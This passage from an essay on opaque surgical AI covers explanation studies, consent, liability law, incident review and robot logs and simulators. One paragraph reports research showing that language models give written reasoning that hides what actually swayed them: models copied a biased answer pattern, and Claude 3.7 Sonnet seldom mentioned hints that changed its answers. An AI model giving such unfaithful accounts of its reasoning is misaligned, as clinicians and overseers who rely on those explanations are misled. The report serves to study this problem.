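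Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and people rely on experts whose explanations don't match their actual reasoning. In one experiment they cite, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when the input changed. A doctor who can do that has some understanding of the system, even if she knows nothing about its internal workings. They also suggest ways to limit the risks, such as making doctors commit to their own judgement before seeing the program's output.

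The defence works for a doctor deciding how far to trust an output, because an approximation can help her even when its details are wrong. It is much weaker for an accident investigator, who needs to know what actually caused a particular cut. Whether approximations do help doctors has to be tested in experiments.

### What clinicians did with the explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and gave them written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients in respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. On two cases without AI, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions. For three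 of these, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for instance by making it predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that heat maps revealed the AI's bias by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Clinicians shown the heat maps did about two points better than those who weren't, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heat maps may have helped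 somewhat, but they probably did not undo most of the harm from the biased AI.

Heat maps have done better in other experiments. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's prediction alone. Those with heat maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The task may explain the difference. If a map marks a lesion, a radiologist can look at that spot and check whether the lesion is there. But a map that highlights the collarbones helps her only if she works out what that implies about the model and then discards its prediction.

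In a third study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review that reports this result, rated only eight of the studies it examined as having a low risk of bias.

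Many experiments also leave out the cases that matter most for safety, those in which the program gives wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found a benefit, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with the program raises their score, including an explanation that would persuade them just as well if the program were wrong.

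Only one of these results is closely related to surgery. Researchers trained a system to rate surgeons' skill from video and had it highlight the moments behind each rating. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023) found the highlighting less reliable for some groups of surgeons than for others. For needle handling, for example, it scored about 0.54 when the patient's prostate was small and 0.47 when it was large. An explanation method can therefore be less reliable for some patients than for others, so it needs testing on different kinds of patient, just like the system it explains.

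### Explanations in sentences

Language models can produce explanations in words, which doctors find easier to follow than coloured pixels. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a bare diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The bare diagnosis added 5 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

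Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the model was wrong, radiologists accepted its answer 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning, 63% to 80% of the time if they saw a list, and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a bare diagnosis. The reasoning seems instead to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct answers. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. When the researchers kept only cases on which every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

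A model that explains its answer in writing may not have reached it in the way it describes. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A medical model could likewise be swayed by an irrelevant detail in a patient's notes and still give a plausible clinical argument for its answer.

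A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) contrasts hard problems, which a model can solve only by writing out intermediate steps, with easy ones, where it writes an explanation only because its training rewarded that. On a hard problem, the later steps depend on the earlier ones, so a reader can see part, but not all, of the computation that produced the answer.

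The gallbladder robot's English instructions pass this test fairly well, because its second network acts on them, so the words help cause the robot's movements. Engineers can confirm this by changing an instruction and checking that the robot does something else. If the company instead added a language model that watched the video and described the robot's actions, the commentary might sound better but would be much weaker evidence of why the robot moved.

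### Less accurate but better used

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretable models on different grounds. They grant, for the sake of argument, that such models are less accurate, but argue that patients may still do better with them. This is because doctors tend to reject programs they can't understand, particularly in their own field and after seeing the program make a mistake. Even if this reluctance is a prejudice, they say, designers have to take it into account.

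In an invented example, doctors alone get 75% of diagnoses right, an opaque program 90% and an interpretable one 85%. If the doctors always follow the interpretable program, 85% of patients get the right diagnosis. If they follow the opaque one for a random half of patients and rely on themselves for the rest, only 82.5% do. To exceed 85%, they would have to follow the opaque program more than two thirds of the time.

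So the argument depends on how doctors behave, and none of the experiments above settles that. They compared an opaque system with and without an explanation, but testing this argument requires comparing an opaque system with a less accurate one that doctors can read. The nearest evidence is from outside medicine and is discouraging. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow it more sensibly. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had more to take in.

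### When the robot acts by itself

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's argument gives no reason to prefer an interpretable robot when no doctor comes between the machine and the patient. If Hinton's opaque robot cures 90% of patients and an interpretable one cures 85%, there is nobody to misread the output and so close that gap.

Explanations could still make care safer if a surgeon stands by to stop the robot, as any early version would surely require. The supervisor then has to judge, within seconds, whether the robot is about to make a mistake. Suppose the opaque robot would cure 90 of 100 patients if left alone. Its supervisor catches three of the ten failures in time to cure those patients. But she also takes over 20 operations that were going well, and since she cures 80% of her own patients, four of those 20 are not cured. The result is 89 cures, one fewer than without her. An interpretable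 robot might cure only 88 by itself. But if it shows what it is about to cut, so that the supervisor catches six of its 12 failures and interrupts only five good operations, the result is 93 cures.

These figures are invented too, but they show that a hospital would need to measure the cure rate of the robot and its supervisor together. They also suggest that an explanation must be quick to check to be useful. A surgeon with two seconds to act can't use a heat map that takes a minute to interpret, but can quickly check a line on the screen that marks the next cut and names the structure under it.

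Engineers need explanations for a different purpose and have more time. A robot trained on recordings could learn something like the asthma rule. If assistants usually clipped a certain small vessel before the camera came in, the recordings would show surgeons cutting through that area without trouble, and the robot might learn that this is safe. In a hospital where nobody clips the vessel first, the patient would bleed. An engineer who could see what the robot had learned might notice the problem before the first operation. Even an imperfect post-hoc method would be useful if it prompted her to run the right test.

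Researchers could run an experiment like that of Jabbour and colleagues to find out what helps supervisors. They would show surgeons recorded or simulated operations, some with the robot's labels on the screen and some without, and plant a wrong label or a badly placed cut in a few of them. The researchers would then count how many bad cuts the surgeons stopped in time and how many good ones they interrupted.

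## Consent, challenge and compensation when no reasons can be given

A robot that cures more patients than any surgeon will still injure some of them. Suppose Nora, a professional trumpeter, has cancer of the parotid, a salivary gland in front of the ear. The facial nerve, which moves the muscles on one side of the face, runs through this gland. In a hypothetical trial, an opaque robot cured 90% of such patients and permanently paralysed one side of the face in 4%, while human surgeons cured 80% and caused this paralysis in 2%. Nora chooses the robot. It removes the tumour but cuts the nerve, and she can no longer close her left eye or play the trumpet.

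Surgeons sometimes cut the facial nerve on purpose because the cancer has grown into it. Nora could have asked a human surgeon whether that was the reason, but nobody can tell her why the robot cut hers.

### What Nora has to know beforehand

The leading British case on consent is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk because she thought most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left severely disabled. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know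 that this particular patient would.

A 4% risk of facial paralysis is material to almost anyone, and especially to a trumpeter. The judges added that whether a risk is material depends on how the injury would affect the patient's life and what alternatives she has, as well as on the percentage. They also said that a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". Giving Nora a file of the robot's internal numbers would therefore not make her consent any better informed.

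A surgeon may still have to tell the patient that the robot is opaque. Chappell and Teven (2023) argue in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* that surgeons can't know exactly how such a system works and must say so, along with what they do and don't know about its results. Chappell and Teven add that true consent might be impossible until extensive experience has shown a procedure to be safe. That seems too strong, because people validly consent to experimental treatments in trials, as long as someone tells them honestly how little is known.

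"Nobody knows how it works" is also too vague to help Nora decide. She would find it more useful to hear that few patients in the trial had a tumour as close to the nerve as hers, that the maker has updated the software since, or that the robot gives its supervisor no warning before a cut. In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues say surgeons should also explain which parts of the operation the AI performs, whether they can override it, how much experience they have with it, and how the results might differ without it. They warn that some patients will expect the machine never to make mistakes.

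The law in roughly half of American states requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, following *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case about a young man whose surgeon had not mentioned a 1% risk of paralysis. Most of the other states require only what doctors customarily disclose, so if surgeons don't usually mention opacity, Nora's surgeon needn't either.

If her surgeon never mentioned the 4% risk, Nora must also prove that knowing it would have changed her decision. Montgomery won this point largely because her own obstetrician had said that she would have chosen a caesarean. Nora would have to persuade a judge that she would have accepted a ten-point lower chance of cure to reduce her risk of paralysis by two points. A trumpeter might well have done so. But most American courts ask what a reasonable person in her position would have chosen, which makes her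 claim harder. In both countries, the evidence is the trial's figures, the notes of the conversation and what Nora cares about, and the claim does not depend on why the robot cut the nerve.

### Sharing a decision with a doctor

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that patients need to know more than the figures and side effects. In the ideal they defend, doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. They imagine a program that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts and gives the treatment she would prefer a low chance of success. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but can't explain why the program ranks them as it does. They conclude that she can't make an informed and rational decision.

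They also answer the comparison with unexplained drugs. A doctor who prescribes such a drug can at least say who took part in the trials and how researchers tested it. But a program's ranking may depend on hundreds of facts, from coffee consumption to holidays in Italy, that form no pattern a person could understand.

This is a good objection to the program in their example, because the woman wants to know what about her counts against the treatment she prefers. It is much weaker against Nora's choice of surgeon, because her doctor can tell her who took part in the robot's trial and how they fared, as with a drug. Their argument would apply to Nora if an opaque program had also advised her to have the operation, or decided how much of the gland to remove.

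### Challenging a diagnosis and challenging an operation

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that explaining an AI diagnosis should mean giving the patient what she needs to contest it. They list four kinds of information:

- what data about her the system used
- what biases the system may have
- how well it performs, and how anyone tested this
- how the system and the health professionals divided the work

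A patient can challenge a diagnosis in some ways without knowing the system's reasons. If the program read another patient's scan by mistake, she can have the hospital run it again on the right one. If it does badly on people her age, she can ask for a doctor to make the diagnosis without it. To show that the program drew a bad conclusion from good data, she needs a second opinion, as she would with a doctor whose reasoning she couldn't follow.

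A hospital can repeat a diagnosis but cannot undo an operation, so the most urgent purpose of Nora's challenge is to get the damage repaired. A surgeon may be able to rejoin the nerve or bridge the gap with a piece of another nerve, but the chances of success fall over the following months as the muscles waste away. She may therefore benefit more from a second surgeon's examination this week than from a verdict in three years.

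A pathologist can also look for cancer in the cut nerve. If the cancer had grown into it, cutting it may well have been right. If the nerve was healthy, the cut was probably a mistake. Nora can therefore learn a good deal about whether the cut was justified without learning what caused it. The cause matters more to the next patient, because a robot that was right by luck may cut a healthy nerve next time.

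Nora can later bring a challenge to have her medical record corrected, make the hospital pay for her eye care, and stop it from using the robot on similar tumours until someone has investigated. All of this depends on the hospital having kept records and appointed someone with the power to act on her complaint.

### Whether the public is owed an explanation

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure makes a political argument for explanations, based on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that those with power over others must justify its use with reasons everyone could accept. Maclure admits that human minds are opaque too, but argues that institutions such as courts and review boards compensate for this, and that opaque AI has no equivalent. He wants the law to require organisations to be able to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He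 also criticises Hinton for supporting medical AI that can't explain its decisions.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that the institutions already exist. Before a medical AI system reaches a patient, it may have to pass an ethics board, several stages of trials, a device regulator and, in a public health service, a body that decides whether it is worth the money. Da Silva argues that public reason requires good reasons for letting hospitals use the system and a chance to challenge that decision, but has never required a full account of how a medical tool works.

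This argument is convincing about the decision to allow the robot, since Nora can understand and dispute a decision based on its cure and injury rates. It is less convincing about her own injury, which none of those bodies reviewed. If a human surgeon had cut the nerve, colleagues could have questioned the surgeon about it. Da Silva also claims to defend only "at least lower risk" systems that have passed rigorous tests, and a surgical robot is high-risk. Allowing one would require a much better investigation after each serious injury than existing approval bodies provide.

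### Rights to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found her credit too poor. The Court of Justice of the EU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, though telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that an authority or court has to balance the two sides' interests if a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret.

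Nora would have trouble using this right because it covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If a surgeon supervised the robot and could stop it, the hospital would argue that the robot's decisions were not solely automated. Even without a supervisor, it is unclear whether a single cut counts as a "decision".

If the right did apply, a post-hoc approximation might not satisfy it, because the approximation may not describe what the robot did. But engineers could run the same software on altered versions of the recording and tell Nora, for example, that the robot would have spared the nerve if the picture had shown less blood. That might satisfy the judges, and it would be useful for her to know.

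Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also contains a right to an explanation. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026. Medical devices are not on that list. They count as high-risk under a different provision, Article 6(1), according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025). Article 86 therefore doesn't cover the robot, and a patient with a severed nerve has a less clear right to an explanation than a customer who can't get a phone contract. Article 86 could cover a program that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first, because Annex III lists such programs. Even then, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out, it applies only where the GDPR gives no such right.

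### Proving that someone was at fault

Nora may care less about an explanation than about money to replace her income. Some ways of getting that money depend more on the robot's reasons than others.

| Claim | What Nora has to show | Main evidence | Need for the robot's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor disclosure | She would have chosen differently if she had known the risk | Notes of the conversation, trial results | None |
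| Negligent surgeon or hospital | Someone was careless, and this caused the injury | Video, training and maintenance records | Usually little |
| Defective design, US | In many states, a safer design would have spared the nerve | Expert analysis, comparison with other designs | Often considerable |
| Defective product, EU | The robot was defective and this caused the injury, or in complex cases probably so | The maker's records, injury rates | Little, if the court eases the burden of proof |
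| No-fault scheme | The treatment caused an injury that the scheme covers | Medical records | None |

In a malpractice claim, the patient has to show that a professional did worse than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused the injury. If a surgeon had cut a nerve, experts would compare her movements with those of a competent surgeon. No person moved the robot's instruments, so experts have to examine how people used and supervised it. The surgeon may have used it on a kind of tumour it had not been tested on, or failed to stop it when the danger was obvious.

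Hashimoto and colleagues report that surgeons generally accept final responsibility for the patient even when AI assists them, and that courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool. A hospital can also be negligent if it fails to check the system before buying it, install necessary updates or stop using it when its results get worse. A lawyer can prove any of these failures from ordinary records.

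But perhaps everyone was careful. Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, but that inference is hard to draw here because careful surgeons also damage facial nerves. Nora then gets nothing from the surgeon or the hospital. A patient injured by a careful human surgeon would also get nothing, so opacity doesn't cause all of her difficulties.

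### Suing the maker in the United States

American law recognises three main kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, which is unlikely in software because every copy is the same. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. In 2017, Washington State's highest court held that the maker of the da Vinci robot had a duty to warn the hospitals that bought it, not just the surgeons who used it. To prove a failure to warn, Nora needs evidence of what the company knew and what it told the hospital.

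The third kind is a defect in the design, and many states require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Opacity weakens the patient's case most here. An engineer can identify the faulty part in a failed brake and describe a better one, but Nora's expert can't identify the faulty numbers among millions in the network or say how training it differently would have saved her nerve.

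Nora may be able to get around this by pointing to a missing safeguard. Surgeons already use monitors that sound an alarm when an instrument irritates the facial nerve. If the robot had none, her expert could argue that a design in which a monitor stopped the instrument would have prevented the injury, whatever the network was responding to.

Federal law may block the claim before it reaches a jury. A 1976 statute prevents states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to federal ones, a rule known as preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's heart artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Supreme Court held that the patient couldn't sue over the catheter's design or labelling because the FDA had approved both through its most demanding review. The Court had decided in 1996 that manufacturers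 generally don't get this protection for devices cleared through a lighter process, which relies mainly on similarity to an existing product.

An autonomous robot surgeon would probably need the most demanding review, so its maker would probably have this protection. Nora could still claim that the company broke the federal requirements, for instance by installing software that the FDA had not approved. She would need the version history and the approval documents to show this, but not the robot's reasons. But if the company met the FDA's requirements, she might have no claim against it, even if a better design would have spared her nerve.

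### The new European rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful, and it expressly counts software as a product. The directive covers products that first go on sale or into use from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 law still covers those already on the market. A major software update could bring an older robot under the new rules, because a product that its maker substantially modifies counts as newly available from the date of the change.

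The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting its trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. It must also presume this if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, which can include a requirement to keep logs.

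The most important provision for opaque systems applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its link with the injury, is likely, and the court will presume it. The European Union cites machine learning as an example of such complexity in the recitals, which explain the reasoning behind the law. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its features make her case harder to prove. The company can still try to rebut the presumption.

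Nora's main problem would be showing that the robot was probably defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The company would say that she got the same robot that was tested in the trial, with its 4% risk and its ten extra cures. A warning about the risk does not excuse a defective product, but a known risk is not necessarily a defect.

Statistics could help Nora if the robot has become worse. Suppose the paralysis rate rose from 4% to 10% after an update, in similar patients. The old version would then have avoided six of every ten injuries, so there is a 60% chance that the update caused any particular one. Nora could rely on that figure without knowing what had changed inside the network. Statistics can also defeat a claim. In 2018, about 300 patients with metal hip implants lost a case in an English court because they couldn't prove that their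 implants failed more often than others.

The directive also lets a maker escape liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence, which could matter a great deal for opaque robots, depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have explained it. A maker might argue that nobody could have found this weakness among millions of numbers, but the defence should fail if tests on tumours close to the nerve would have exposed the danger. Member states may also exclude the defence for certain kinds of product.

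Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale. Someone injured in 2038 by a robot sold in 2027 would therefore have no claim, unless a substantial update had restarted the ten-year period.

These rules apply to manufacturers and others who supply the product, not to a surgeon or hospital that uses it carelessly. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022, partly to help people prove fault, but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for their return, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. Until they agree, Nora's claim against a careless hospital depends on her country's law.

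### Paying without finding fault

Some countries avoid most of these disputes by compensating patients without asking who was to blame. New Zealand's state accident insurer pays for injuries caused by medical treatment, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. The insurer doesn't cover injuries that were a necessary part or an ordinary consequence of the treatment. If the cancer had grown into Nora's nerve, she might get nothing, so her claim could depend on the pathologist's report. Sweden's patient insurance mainly covers injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided. Experts can judge that in Nora's case from the scans and the video, even if they know nothing about the robot's software.

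The European Union lets member states use such compensation schemes when nobody is liable under the directive or the liable company has gone bankrupt. A country could also require robot makers to pay into a fund that compensates every injured patient. If robots performed 10,000 operations like Nora's each year and paralysed 4% of the patients, the fund would have to compensate 400 people. At €150,000 each, that would cost €60 million a year, or €6,000 per operation. A hospital could compare the €60 million with the value of the 1,000 extra cures.

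If every company pays a levy of €6,000 per operation whatever its record, none of them reduces its payments by making its robot safer. If the levy is proportional to each robot's injury rate, a company that halves the number of paralysed patients also halves its payments. Such a fund could pay Nora within months without anyone having to find out why the robot cut her nerve, so the next patient whose nerve runs the same way could suffer the same injury.

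## Learning from failures without knowing the system's reasons

To protect the next patient like Nora, the hospital has to learn from her operation. Surgeons have reviewed individual cases systematically for more than a century. In the 1910s Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, urged hospitals to follow every patient long enough to find out whether the treatment had worked and, if not, why. At his own small hospital he counted 123 errors among 337 patients, sorted them by causes such as lack of skill or poor judgement, and published the results.

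### What a review takes from the surgeon

At a morbidity and mortality conference, the surgeons of a department discuss recent deaths and complications. A surgeon who operated describes what she saw, what she decided and what she would now do differently. If she says she mistook the facial nerve for a strand of scar tissue, her colleagues can watch for the same mistake in their own operations. Her account also shows whether she accepts responsibility. Charles Bosk, a sociologist who observed surgeons at an American teaching hospital in the 1970s, found that senior surgeons forgave honest mistakes of technique and judgement much more readily than attempts to hide them.

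Any member of staff can file an incident report, so this method doesn't depend on the surgeon, but somebody has to notice a problem and write it down. In 2012, inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients.

After a serious injury, a hospital may do a root-cause analysis. A small team uses records and interviews to reconstruct what happened, and keeps asking why each step happened. Suppose a surgeon cut a nerve because she hadn't seen the latest scan, and the scan was missing because two computer systems weren't connected. The team may need the surgeon to tell them that she operated without the scan, but they can find the other causes without her. Connecting the two systems then protects later patients from the same failure.

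An operating-room recorder documents an operation without relying on anyone's account of it. Teodor Grantcharov, a surgeon who developed one in Toronto, named it the OR Black Box after aircraft flight recorders, so the name means almost the opposite of Hinton's "black box". It records video from inside the patient, audio and video of the room, and the patient's vital signs. In 132 keyhole operations, his team found a median of 20 errors per operation, most of which the surgeons would probably never have reported. The recordings don't show what the surgeon was thinking, such as which tissue she believed she was cutting.

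Reviewers can't get an explanation of a failure from an opaque robot, so they need substitutes. The most useful is replay, in which engineers rerun the robot's software on the pictures it recorded.

| Method | What the surgeon's account adds | Possible substitute for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Conference | What she saw, intended and would change | Video and replays, with the robot's anatomy labels if it makes any |
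| Incident report | Often nothing, because others can file it | Staff reports, plus automatic alerts when a person takes over |
| Root-cause analysis | Why she took a particular step | Replays with one condition changed |
| Recorder | Nothing | The same recording, plus the robot's commands and measurements |

### Logs and replay

A good log contains the camera images, the movements the policy output, the commands that reached the motors, the measured positions of the arms, the software version and the times when a person took control. By comparing these, engineers can find out which part of the robot failed. If the policy output a movement of 2 mm and the arm moved 6 mm, they should examine the motors and the controller, the conventional software that turns the policy's output into motor commands. If the arm's movement matched the policy's output, they should examine the policy.

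They can then replay the moments before the injury and change one thing at a time, which they couldn't do with a human surgeon. In Nora's case they might remove some of the blood from the picture, brighten the picture or imitate a different camera. If the robot cuts the nerve in 95 of 100 versions with heavy bleeding but five of 100 with light bleeding, they know that the amount of blood matters, although they still don't know how the network processes it. The hospital could then require the robot to stop when bleeding is heavy.

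Replay has technical limits. Some policies start each movement from random numbers, so a replay may differ from the operation unless the log includes those numbers. Once the robot moves differently in the replay, the recorded pictures no longer show what it would have seen next. Engineers can establish that it would have steered away from the nerve, but not whether it would have hit an artery two seconds later.

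### The appendix operations in Seoul

The September 2026 rabbit study by Yee and colleagues shows how much researchers can learn about a failure from logs. The team attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, totaling 135 minutes. Most were rehearsals in which the surgeon pressed the pedal for the electric cutting current while the current was off. A policy trained on the recordings then operated on four other rabbits in a single day, with the current on.

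The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to indicate which of four phases the operation had reached: approaching the appendix with the gripper, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. In three rabbits the policy went from the first approach to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. All four animals survived the week of observation.

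In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon handed over control. A safety program that keeps the joints from reaching their limits stopped the arm before the policy had any effect on the tissue, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues therefore attribute this failure to the controller, not the policy. Neither that conclusion nor the obvious remedy, checking the joint positions before handing over, requires understanding the neural network.

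The same logs ruled out some other suspected faults in the policy. The instruments pivot where they pass through the body wall, and the robot was supposed to stop if a shaft strayed more than 5 mm from that point. The deviation never exceeded 0.84 mm while the policy was in control, and a person was steering the robot whenever it passed 5 mm that day. The instrument's jaws were closed, as they should have been, at every recorded moment when the policy applied the cutting current.

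Blaming the controller for the failed fourth operation improves the policy's record to three out of three. But the whole robot treats the patient, so a hospital deciding whether to buy the robot should still count that operation as a failure.

The network meant to recognise the phase of the operation did so badly with the endoscope used in the live rabbits. It had already failed on a dead rabbit, typically jumping to the last phase within about ten seconds, so the surgeon had to choose the phase instead. Yee and colleagues could measure the failure in the live animals by comparing the network's output with the surgeon's choices. The failure was easy to detect because the correct phase was obvious to a surgeon, but there is no similar reference for judging whether the policy should have cut 1 mm further to the left.

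### Simulated operations

A simulator can generate the pictures that a replay lacks. Yee and colleagues used one to compare 31 designs for their policy, and their results show the risk of relying on recordings alone. As they retrained more of the network that processes the pictures, the policy's predicted movements came closer to the surgeon's on recordings held back from training, and the average error fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But in the simulator, the share of runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each share comes from only 16 runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. A likely reason is that small errors add up and take the robot into positions the surgeon was never in.

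Most simulators calculate how tissue bends from its physical properties, which is difficult for soft organs. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model that generates video. It takes the current picture and the policy's next 12 planned movements, and produces 12 pictures of what might follow. The policy responds to the last picture, and the cycle repeats. The team tested three policies, each half trained and fully trained, on four sewing tasks, with ten attempts at each task on a real robot and ten in the simulator.

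The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect, but the simulator overstated success by an average of 14 percentage points. In some of its videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it. When the team trained the simulator only on successful attempts, it overstated success by 32.5 points. In a small test on pig gallbladders, the policy succeeded in eight of nine simulated trials and seven of nine real ones.

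The simulator is accurate enough to help developers choose which policies to test on real tissue, but not to clear a robot after an accident. If it can show a missed needle as caught, it could also show a blade passing safely beside a nerve that the blade would really have cut. To improve the simulator, developers most need recordings of the failures that hospitals would most like to forget.

### Training on failed attempts

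Engineers can also use failures to train the robot itself. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot that steers an endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, through a 10 mm hole in a piece of silicone. Between rounds of tests, an AI coding agent analysed the results and revised the robot's policy, while people approved each version and controlled an emergency stop.

The first design combined a policy for aiming the tube with a rule for pushing it forward, and both had looked sound on recorded data. On the real robot, the tube typically lunged forward within 0.15 seconds, and the operator had to stop all 16 attempts. The agent then developed a different policy. Its first generation succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts, and the next three in 8, 14 and 17.

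In the third generation, the agent began training the policy on failed attempts, using a crude rule to alter their records. It set the recorded forward movement to zero in the last 35% of each failed attempt and at any earlier moment when the tube was moving forward while bending sharply, but left the steering unchanged. It then trained the policy on these altered records together with successful ones, and the policy learned where to stop pushing even though nobody had worked out why it had pushed.

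For comparison, the researchers repeatedly trained another policy only on its own successes. They then tested both policies seven times on each of six windpipes from dead pigs.

| Test | Final policy | Policy trained only on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Silicone | 17 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| First three windpipes | 21 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Three more windpipes | 16 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| The same three, with matched control settings | 16 of 21 | 7 of 21 |

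The perfect score on the first three windpipes is the most striking result but not the most reliable, because the researchers ran all seven attempts with the final policy on each windpipe before testing the other policies on the same, already used tissue. For the second group, they alternated the policies, and the final policy failed five times. A novice and an experienced operator who steered the endoscope themselves each succeeded in all 21 attempts.

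Ng and colleagues say their comparison can't isolate the effect of training on failures. The two policies had learned from different sets of successes and used different control settings, such as how strongly the tube bends in response to a command. Giving the successes-only policy the final policy's settings raised its score from 4 to 7. The improvement from 2 to 8 successes between the first two generations also came before the agent had used any failures. Training on failures probably helped, since the successes-only policy stopped improving at 3 of 21 on silicone, but the size of the effect is unknown.

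The method also depends on quick feedback. Everyone could see at once whether the tube had gone through the hole. But if a cancer returns two years after an operation, nobody can say which of the robot's thousands of movements to change. A severed nerve is easier to learn from, because surgeons can usually find the moment of injury on the video. The retrained policy is a new version, so it needs testing, and perhaps a regulator's approval, before it treats anyone.

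### Human learning against a frozen robot

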